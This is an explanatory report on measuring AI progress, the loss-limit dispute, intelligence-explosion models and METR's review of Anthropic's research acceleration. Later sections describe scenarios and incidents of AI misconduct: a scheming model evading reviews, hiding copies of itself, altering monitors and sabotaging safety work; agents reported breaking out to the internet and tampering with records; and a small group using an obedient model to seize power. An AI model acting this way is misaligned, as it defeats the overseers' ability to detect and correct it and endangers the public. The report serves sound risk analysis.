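Even a strong general factor has two possible explanations, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In a deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on all kinds of tasks, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In a contingent world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

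Which explanation is right matters a great deal for hidden dangers such as hacking. If the deep explanation is right, a company that only tries to build a better chatbot will also get a model that is better at hacking. If the contingent one is right, hacking ability improves when a company trains for it or for something close to it, and the quality of the chatbot is a poor clue to whether that has happened. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent explanation. It thinks companies' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, though that training could carry over well to other tasks.

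The "general" factor also covers a narrower range of abilities than its name suggests. The index requires tests with scores between 0 and 1, so Epoch AI leaves out rankings such as WebDev Arena, where people choose between the work of two models. Such rankings are a common way to judge the qualities ordinary users care about. None of the twelve benchmarks with the most weight in the first component asks a model to produce an image or a video. Cybersecurity is nearly absent too, and according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the group had to add 34 benchmarks to build a separate cyber index. The correlations mostly concern science questions, mathematics, programming and puzzles, so they are weak evidence about whether a model that makes better videos is also better at attacking networks.

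Epoch AI scales its separate scores for mathematics and software to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they cannot be used to compare how fast AI is improving in the two fields. They can still reveal that Claude is unusually good at software for a model of its general ability, or that one model made a sudden jump in one field.

### When shared progress is hard to see

Even if the deep explanation is entirely right and one ability drives all capabilities, visible progress could still be a bad guide to hidden progress, as the ECI formula shows.

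Two imaginary tasks both have a steepness of 0.1: an easy consumer task, such as answering an everyday question, with a difficulty of 100, and a dangerous task with a difficulty of 150. A model with a capability of 130 has an expected score of about 95% on the easy task, because the exponent is −0.1 × (130 − 100) = −3 and 1 / (1 + e^(−3)) is about 0.95. The table gives the expected scores on both tasks as capability rises.

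| Capability | Easy consumer task | Dangerous task |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 27% | 0.2% |
| 110 | 73% | 2% |
| 130 | 95% | 12% |
| 150 | 99% | 50% |
| 170 | 99.9% | 88% |

When the model goes from 130 to 150, its success rate rises from 95% to 99% on the easy task and from 12% to 50% on the dangerous one. Most users would notice almost no change. Yet in one sense the model has improved equally at both tasks, because a 20-point rise multiplies the odds of success on each by about 7.4. The odds go from 20 to 1 up to about 148 to 1 on the easy task, and from about 1 to 7.4 up to even on the dangerous one.

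A frequent user might notice that the model had become more reliable. Someone who asks ten questions a week would go from one wrong answer every two weeks to one every fifteen weeks. But they would have no reason to suspect from this that the model had gone from usually failing at something dangerous to succeeding half the time.

The top of the table shows the opposite pattern. Between 90 and 110, performance on the easy task improves greatly while the dangerous task stays almost impossible. In this example, the public is most impressed when the danger is negligible and loses interest as the danger grows.

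Real tests differ similarly in difficulty, even within one subject. In data from Epoch AI, GPT-5 mini, with an ECI of about 142, scored 78% on a mock mathematics contest and 19% on the much harder FrontierMath. In an example from the blog post *A benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50% locates a model's ECI to within 0.75 points, but a near-perfect score of 95% locates it only to within 4.

In this example, progress on the visible task doesn't track progress on the dangerous one because the visible task is easy. A visible task with a difficulty near 150 would track it closely, and people who give chatbots hard problems have a better view of progress. Most people don't give them hard problems, since the most common use is looking up basic information. The example also simplifies the dangerous task. Passing a test half the time does not mean a 50% chance of catastrophe, for the same reasons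 that the biological path in the previous section is long.

Still, 20 points is a large change in what agents can do. When the ECI launched, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI completes half the time. If that relationship held, 20 points would mean four doublings, for example from half-hour tasks to eight-hour ones.

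So the objection is partly right. People who see chatbots improving can reasonably infer that less visible abilities are probably improving too, but those abilities may keep improving even when chatbots seem to have stopped.

### Training favours answers a computer can check

Actual progress is probably less even than in the example. Karpathy's explanation is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so code and mathematics should improve faster than prose or advice. The timing of recent progress is consistent with this. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two years before, with the faster growth starting in April 2024. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared at roughly that time, and laboratories turned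 more to reinforcement learning.

The blogger nostalgebraist points out in a recent entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models drove the 2024 acceleration, while Anthropic's sped up only in late 2025. Each company's rate of improvement roughly doubled once. We would expect this if both gained from large-scale reinforcement learning at different times, although others attribute Anthropic's later acceleration to help from coding agents.

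We cannot tell from the timing whether code and mathematics improved faster than other abilities. The measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* include the ECI, METR's time horizon and a composite of mathematics tests, which all lean towards tasks with checkable answers. Nobody has an equally good series for the quality of advice. Comparing models that had nearly the same training before reinforcement learning would show more clearly what it adds, and a dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 produced the figures to do this.

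### The dispute over perplexity

Developers train a language model in two main stages, pretraining and then reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast amount of text. The pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, if the logarithms are natural, so lower is better for both. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options.

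In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed this measure as a shared standard. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a model to predict text well. This is close to the underlying explanation of why capabilities improve together. If it is right, this one measure tracks the source of every capability, whether or not the public can see it.

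Pachocki wanted laboratories to adopt shared limits based on loss and other measurements, and to stay below each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that, a week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent AI may become, with safeguards required before each increase.

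OpenAI also published its own loss figures, which gave critics some of their strongest evidence. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, observed that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Yet the two models differ greatly in use. The post concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, and that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. It also warns that losses are hard to compare between companies because models differ in their training data and in how they split text into tokens.

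Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's loss curve in return. He called loss an excellent research tool that is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he found three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The most important is that loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. The table lists OpenAI's losses beside scores on AECI, Anthropic's own capability index, as reported by the Chinese technology writer 极客慢生活 (2026) in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*.

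| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, with almost the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a limit on loss alone would have blocked GPT-4.5 first and allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's models show a smaller version of the same pattern, with the AECI rising from 130 to 140 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet while the loss hardly changed.

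These figures come from a competitor's index, the AECI. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out that Anthropic includes internal benchmarks in the index, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. If the AECI, like the ECI, relies heavily on tasks with checkable answers, a 22-point gain may partly reflect greater improvement on the kinds of task reinforcement learning trains than on others. That would weaken the AECI as a measure of general ability, but it would strengthen the case that progress is uneven.

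The second drawback Kaplan raised, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), is that companies could easily evade the limit by changing their training methods so that the loss looks worse but the model is no weaker. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries more risk of teaching models to act against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the practice settings in which models earn rewards, and says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

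Pachocki had allowed for other measurements from the start, so the two scientists differ mainly over how much to rely on loss as a measure. Kaplan would also measure a model's overall capability once training is complete, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Ordinary users can judge the first of these only in part and the other two hardly at all.

Even a perfect measure of general progress might not show when a particular danger will arise. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, remarked of OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. A model can learn to break into networks without any visible bend in the curve.

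### One model, two levels of access

The capabilities users see also depend on what a company lets them do. Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Fable is generally available, with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

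Here the hidden and visible capabilities have certainly improved together, because they belong to one model, but users don't have the same access to both. If a Fable user asks for help breaking into a network and is refused, they learn something about Anthropic's safeguards, but not whether the model could have done it.

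## How could automating AI research lead to a catastrophe?

Automating AI research could lead to a catastrophe indirectly, because AI that helps to build better AI may bring every other dangerous capability sooner and leave people less time to respond. In 1964 the computer scientist I. J. Good predicted that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a period in which AI compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark are among its co-authors. The paper concentrates on software because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips need years of manufacturing and construction.

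### From writing code to choosing experiments

In July 2025 CSET held a closed workshop on automating AI research, with participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. The resulting report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), arranges the work as a ladder, with the tasks that look easiest to automate at the bottom.

| Rung | Typical work | Benchmarks known in January 2026 |
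|---|---|---|
| Strategy and leadership | Setting directions and priorities, coordinating projects | None |
| Ideas | Proposing experiments, working out what the results mean | None |
| Experiments | Setting up tests, gathering data, analysing results | A few |
| Engineering | Writing and debugging code, managing clusters of chips | Several |

At the lowest level of automation, an agent writes code for an experiment that a person designed. At the next level, it also starts the experiment, watches for crashes and analyses the results, while a person decides what to try next. Once agents choose the experiments and people at most review those choices, the agents influence what the company learns and what kind of model it builds next.

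AI companies already use AI heavily on the lower rungs. One employee told the workshop that he had used internal tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement learning environments, far more than he could have made alone. There is less evidence about the upper rungs. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, and sometimes beat human experts. Choosing between two ideas is easier than coming up with one worth testing. Toner and colleagues warn that there may be little evidence about the top rungs until shortly before AI can do the whole job.

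### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

Automating one task speeds up the whole job by much less, as a July 2026 note by Thomas Kwa of METR illustrates. Anthropic had reported that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa estimated how much more research this represented, starting with a simple formula:

researcher uplift = M^β

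Here M is the factor by which code output rose, and β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. If that share was half, the uplift is 8^0.5 = 2.83. The formula comes from the Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard economic model of how inputs combine to produce something. It assumes that AI doesn't help with the rest of the job, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues.

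Research also needs computing power, so the overall gain is smaller again:

research speed-up = (researcher uplift)^w × (increase in computing power)^(1−w)

The weight w is the importance of labour relative to computing power. For illustration, if the two matter equally and computing power stays the same, the speed-up is 2.83^0.5, or about 1.7. Kwa uses 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing power, which gives 1.77. With those weights, a company would need a researcher uplift of about 3.5 to double its pace. Anthropic could therefore produce far more code and still report, as it did in April 2026, that AI's effect on its overall progress was "well short of" a doubling.

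The figure of 2.83 hardly depends on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. Kwa tried a wide range of assumptions and got between 2.75 and 2.91, because changes in the time spent coding and in the productivity of each coding hour have nearly opposite effects on total output. If code is a poor substitute, researchers shift to other work and might spend only 17% of their time coding, so AI would have to make each of those hours 23 times as productive to account for the extra code. If code is a good substitute, they might spend 83% of their time coding, with each hour 4.8 times as productive.

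The amount of code is a weaker point, because eight times as many lines may not be eight times as much useful code. AI may write longer programs to do the same thing, or researchers may use it to write programs they once thought not worth writing. If AI code is 1.83 times as long, a rough figure from an earlier METR experiment, the real increase is about 4.4 times. Kwa then estimates an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08, assuming AI helps less with the most important code. But if AI made the rest of the job even 1.3 times as productive, the original 2.83 would rise to 3.22. Kwa's personal best guess is about 2.5, which others at METR dispute. Anthropic measured only the lines of code, and both the uplift and the speed-up are calculated using assumptions about how research works.

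### When progress speeds itself up

A 1.7-fold speed-up would bring dangerous capabilities forward, but it would lead to an intelligence explosion only if each improvement made the next one come sooner. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, works out the conditions under which this would happen, assuming that AI does all the research and computing power is fixed.

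In a simple example, a single AI writes one research paper a month. After two months, its two papers have made the software twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs. Research also gets harder, because the easy discoveries come first. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months, and progress slows. If it takes only three papers, they need a month and a half, and progress speeds up. Progress accelerates when the AI workforce grows faster than research gets harder.

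Eth and Davidson express this with a number, r: how many times software capability doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, meaning all the work anyone has ever done on the problem. If r is 0.7, one doubling of capability takes 1/0.7 = 1.43 doublings of effort, so the total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^1.43 = 2.69. Each doubling of capability then takes 2.69 times as much work as the last. But the AI workforce is now twice as large, so it takes 2.69/2 = 1.35 times as long. In general:

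time for one doubling ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^((1−r)/r)

The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 30 days.

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling compared with the last | 1.35 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Second doubling | 40 days | 30 days | 24 days | 19 days |
| Third doubling | 54 days | 30 days | 19 days | 12 days |
| Fifth doubling | 98 days | 30 days | 12 days | 5 days |
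| Time to become 32 times as capable | about 300 days | 150 days | about 100 days | about 73 days |

When r is above 1, progress accelerates. Taken literally, the formula for r = 1.5 gives infinite capability after about 145 days, which is impossible. r has to fall as software approaches the limits of what a fixed set of chips can do, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

Even if r is below 1, progress could be fast for a while. With r at 0.7, software would become about 32 times as capable in ten months. Eth and Davidson estimated that this very roughly matched the yearly pace of AI progress when they wrote, including the gains from more and better chips. But this progress would start from AI that could already do all of a researcher's work.

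The automated workforce could be very large from the start. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. It would have to stop serving its customers to use all of this capacity for research. The estimate also assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

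### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. For computer vision, Epoch AI measured effort by counting the people who published papers in the field, and its central estimate of r was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson also list Epoch AI's estimates for other software: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how efficiently reinforcement learning uses data, and 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems.

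Eth and Davidson thought these figures missed some kinds of progress, such as better ways of using a model after training, and guessed that r for AI software as a whole was between 1 and 4. They then lowered the guess to between 0.5 and 2, because computing power had grown rapidly in the years the data covered but would stay fixed in their scenario.

Later estimates by Ho and Whitfill range from 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research, but the uncertainty is large and includes values below 1 for two of them. Chan, Winter and colleagues use the average of the central estimates to calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

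That calculation assumes doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by about 2.6. Large teams often duplicate work, so the true figure may well be lower. If doubling the researchers only doubled the pace, the same r would give a tenfold acceleration in nearly two years. But the calculation is cautious in one respect, because it starts from today's pace and ignores any sudden jump when millions of AI researchers begin work.

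Using a single value of r also assumes that a million mediocre researchers can substitute for one brilliant one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of improvement. Efficiency is how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. Improving efficiency alone leaves a growing number of AI researchers waiting for people to finish the tasks AI cannot do, while improving capability alone spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. An explosion therefore requires returns above 1 on both kinds of improvement.

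Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability, based partly on METR's time horizons, and 1.07 for efficiency, barely above the threshold. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations that varied the uncertain inputs. The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency is improving, and published estimates of that rate differ about tenfold. An explosion happened in none of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, but in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, so the 49% is not a forecast.

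### The computing bottleneck

Much AI research consists of training models to test ideas. Twenty million AI researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments, and most of them might spend their time waiting, in which case more labour would add little.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily labour can replace computing power in AI research. In their baseline model, labour replaces computing power easily and an intelligence explosion is plausible. In their alternative model, useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, and labour can hardly replace computing power at all. Their data were limited, and the answer depends almost entirely on which of the two models is right.

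Eth and Davidson reply that AI researchers could find ways around a shortage of chips. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. Researchers can also use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI researchers could catch mistakes before an experiment begins and stop it as soon as the answer is clear. They could also concentrate on improvements that need little computing power, such as better instructions and tools for existing models.

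These replies help most if small experiments are informative. In Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic model, greater efficiency doesn't remove the bottleneck, because it also lets companies train larger models, and the experiments have to grow to match. Chan, Winter and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. They point out that researchers already extrapolate from very small models, but that small experiments may reveal less as the largest models grow.

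Training time could also be a limit. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and AI researchers cannot learn from it until training is far enough along. They could keep improving an existing model instead, or find ways to train new ones faster. Nobody has direct evidence of how much time either approach would save.

### Why new evidence may not settle the argument

Participants in the CSET workshop with strong views tended to fall into two groups. One expected rapid progress to AI far more capable than people, and the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. Toner and colleagues trace the disagreement to different pictures of how automation works:

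- **Explosion:** AI takes over more and more of the research, and each advance speeds up the next.
- **Fizzle:** AI takes over more and more of the research, but discoveries become too hard to find for progress to keep accelerating.
- **Amdahl's law:** AI speeds up some tasks, but the ones it cannot do hold back the whole process. The name comes from a rule in computer science about the slowest part of a system.
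- **Expanding pie:** Whenever AI takes over a task, further progress turns out to need some new kind of human work.

Kwa's analysis counts against a strict form of Amdahl's law, at least for coding. If researchers could use more code only when they also did more of everything else, their code output could at most have doubled, but it rose eightfold. Someone who believes in the bottleneck could reply that most of the extra code is of little use, which counting lines can't rule out.

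The workshop ran into the same difficulty with other evidence. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress saw a sign of limited intelligence, while people who expected fast progress saw a software problem that better tools would soon fix. When AI took over more research tasks, those who expected fast progress saw the start of explosive progress, while those who expected slow progress thought AI was only doing the tasks that are easy to define and check. If nobody has seen a bottleneck, it may not exist, or research may not have reached it yet.

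Despite this, participants broadly agreed that an explosion was possible and that people should prepare for it. They also disagreed about what would happen next. Some thought that AI good enough to automate AI research would be good at almost everything. Others thought it would need large amounts of new data, or slow trial and error, before it could do much in fields such as medicine or manufacturing. In that case, governments might have time to react after an explosion inside a company but before it affected the rest of the world.

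### Dangerous capabilities before society adapts

Everything in the paths to catastrophe that follow is conjecture, except where researchers have already observed a particular step.

Faster research could bring dangerous capabilities before people have defences against them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives an example in which better algorithms normally cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year. With AI doing much of the research, they cut it to a ninth, so a year's progress takes six months. This is double the normal pace, although the report calls it triple. Tripling the pace would cut the computing power to a twenty-seventh.

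Even doubling the speed of AI research could be dangerous if defences cannot speed up to match. Suppose AI that can help design a pandemic virus is four years away, and the world needs five years to build adequate defences. The world is then exposed for one year. If AI research goes twice as fast, that AI arrives in two years, and if the defences still take five, the world is exposed for three.

Biology may be especially prone to this problem. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each patient. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders might both work as fast as AI allows, although organisations can be slow to install security patches.

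This could happen without a hostile AI or a full intelligence explosion, but someone would still have to obtain the capability and use it, and existing safeguards would have to fail. If AI needs slow laboratory work to become good at biology, faster AI research would bring the danger forward by less than the example suggests.

### A misaligned model shapes its successors

Automating AI research could also let a misaligned model influence the models that replace it. Stix and colleagues are most concerned about scheming, in which a misaligned AI pursues its goals secretly and strategically.

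In one scenario, a company tells an AI to improve AI research. The AI cuts the cost of training to a third, so the company gives it more computing power and lets it manage larger projects. Ethics reviews, legal questions and arguments among staff then slow it down. It finds ways around some of these obstacles and gets better results, so it receives rewards for evading control. Over time it comes to seek power and resources for their own sake. It might then hide copies of itself, alter the systems that monitor it, sabotage safety research, or change how the company trains its next model. By the time anyone notices, it may have too much control over the company's computers for people to stop it.

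Researchers have seen some of the early steps. Models have schemed in controlled tests, though not very competently. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 agents to work separately on cybersecurity tests. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. This is evidence that agents can cooperate to evade limits and hide their actions, but these agents were working on a test and did not pass goals on to a new model.

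A model might find it difficult to pass its goals on to its successor. Human researchers have not solved the problem of training an AI to share its maker's goals, and the model would face a version of the same problem. It could avoid some of that difficulty by keeping copies of itself running, but the company might find them, and better models would eventually overtake them.

Whether people would catch such a model depends on the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight research needs and how much it gets. Automation can change both. Chan, Padarath and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it, for example by checking AI-written code for mistakes.

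| | Could widen the gap | Could narrow the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight needed | More code and decisions to check; more AI errors; higher stakes for each decision | Fewer errors, if AI becomes more reliable than people |
| Oversight achieved | Fewer human researchers; staff lose detailed knowledge of the code; results become harder to understand | More time for checking; detailed records of AI work; constant monitoring; better oversight tools |

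Suppose a team writes 100 code changes a week and reviews all of them. If AI then lets the team write 800 and review 200, it leaves 600 unchecked, even though it reviews twice as many as before. The unchecked changes pose less risk if most are harmless and the team can identify the ones that aren't. Companies may also use less oversight than they could afford, because it costs money and slows research.

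### A small group gains decisive power

An obedient AI could be dangerous too, if it obeyed only a few people. In another scenario from Stix and colleagues, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next model. They use the model to make itself much more capable, and then use it for cyber operations, political persuasion and planning. They might intend to seize power from the start or come to do so gradually.

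Secrecy would be easier if progress came from software, because a company that made its existing chips far more productive might not attract the attention that suddenly building huge data centres would. AI could also do some of the work of soldiers and officials, so the group would need fewer people who might refuse to take part or warn others. An AI might even serve one person without the rest of the company knowing. Stix and colleagues give the example of an employee who edits a model's standing instructions to tell it to always act in that employee's interest.

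Very fast AI progress would turn a small lead into a large one. If progress were ten times as fast as today, a three-month lead over rivals would be equal to two and a half years of progress at today's pace. However, those rivals might be automating their research too, and employees might leak what was happening. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that checks on power could be easier to preserve if AI capabilities spread to others. The group would also still have to turn its technical lead into lasting control over a country. No one has observed these later steps. There is good evidence only for the starting condition, which is that companies already use new models for their own research before releasing them.

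According to Chan, Winter and colleagues, an intelligence explosion might turn a state's modest military lead into a decisive one, and rivals who feared this might attack first. A war could therefore start without an intelligence explosion, if enough officials believed one was about to happen.

### Faster research on safety and defence

Automated researchers could also work on preventing these outcomes. Chan, Winter and colleagues report that AI systems working on their own have already found better solutions to one AI safety research problem than human experts did. AI that finds security flaws can help defenders fix them before attackers use them. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that better AI forecasting could help predict when and how someone might carry out a biological or chemical attack.

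Safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research, because success is harder to measure. A benchmark can show that a model has become better at programming, but a model that stops misbehaving in tests may have become safer or may have learned to hide its misbehaviour. Automated researchers rewarded for good test results could produce models that hide their misbehaviour.

Even if automation sped up safety and capabilities research equally, the risk would increase. If both went twice as fast, legislatures, regulators and vaccine factories would have half as much time to respond to each advance. Safety research would have to speed up more than capabilities research to make up for that. Automation makes it easier to shift effort to safety, because a company could reassign millions of AI systems from capabilities research in a day, without hiring or retraining anyone. But its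 rivals could keep theirs working on capabilities.

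## How far has AI research been automated, and can outsiders tell?

At the leading companies, AI now writes most of the code and helps run the experiments, while people choose the direction and judge the results. It is harder to say how much faster this makes the models improve. The best outside evidence comes from METR, which spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and concluded that the company's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

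### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

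METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal measurements of training progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this was more access than METR had expected. METR did not try the unreleased models, and had not asked to, so it relied on the company's records and on what staff said about the models.

Most of the METR team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A task is well specified if its instructions are clear and someone can grade the result. METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Some news coverage left out the restriction to well-specified tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), for example, summarised the finding as Anthropic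 developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the single capability score described earlier. METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a pseudonymous commenter who redrew METR's graph, puts the new rate at 29 points a year, which would make the earlier rate about 15.

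The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate the rise since then, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

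| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| AECI, METR's main analysis | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

METR's overall judgement therefore depends on evidence beyond the benchmark scores. Someone with only the scores could reasonably believe that the acceleration is much smaller.

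### A single jump or a lasting acceleration?

Anthropic's Mythos model scored far above its predecessors. If this jump happened only once, progress should then have returned to its old pace from a higher starting point. If Anthropic's research had sped up, later models should have risen further and further above the old trend.

An invented example shows why recent models matter so much here. Suppose scores had been rising by 15 points a year. In one case, they keep rising at that rate, with a one-time jump of 7 points after six months. In the other, the rate rises to 29 points a year and stays there.

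| Time since the start | Old trend | Old trend plus one jump | Lasting acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7.5 points | 14.5 points | 14.5 points |
| 12 months | 15 points | 22 points | 29 points |

The two cases are indistinguishable after six months but differ by 7 points after a year. A company's staff can see this difference sooner than outsiders, who have to wait for the company to release its newer models.

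Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that the public models in METR's data could, on their own, support a story of steady progress with one jump at Mythos, although he had always doubted it. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He thought adding the unreleased models made that story untenable. Adding them also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR dated each unreleased model by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees.

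The data on internal models do not completely rule out a jump. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fitted the data quite well, which is still an acceleration but a smaller one. The graph has few points, and dprkay had to guess which family some of the unnamed models belonged to.

nostalgebraist disagrees that the public scores hide the change, and sees Anthropic's faster pace since late 2025 in the ordinary ECI, without any internal models. The public data may be too sparse to tell a jump from a steeper trend.

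### How much of it is due to AI?

The figure of 1.9 includes every cause of faster progress, so it is not a research speed-up in the sense used here. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus.

If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, it contributes 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so the research speed-up from AI is about 1.7. Thomas Kwa calculated a similar figure, 1.77, from the growth in Anthropic's code. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but both figures come from people at METR working with Anthropic's data, and each depends on a rough judgement.

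METR is confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models). Other explanations are harder to rule out. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more of them with AI. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI became the main factor later.

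nostalgebraist offers the more sceptical explanation described earlier, that Anthropic benefited late from the large-scale reinforcement learning that sped up progress in OpenAI's models in 2024, when coding agents were still too weak to help much. If so, the growing use of Claude inside Anthropic would be largely a coincidence.

METR's own view of late 2025 is consistent with this. But the two explanations lead to different expectations. If the cause was a new training method, Anthropic's progress should continue at its new pace without getting much faster. If the cause is AI assistance, the pace should keep rising as the assistants improve, and OpenAI's should rise a second time now that its researchers use agents heavily. One year of scores is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

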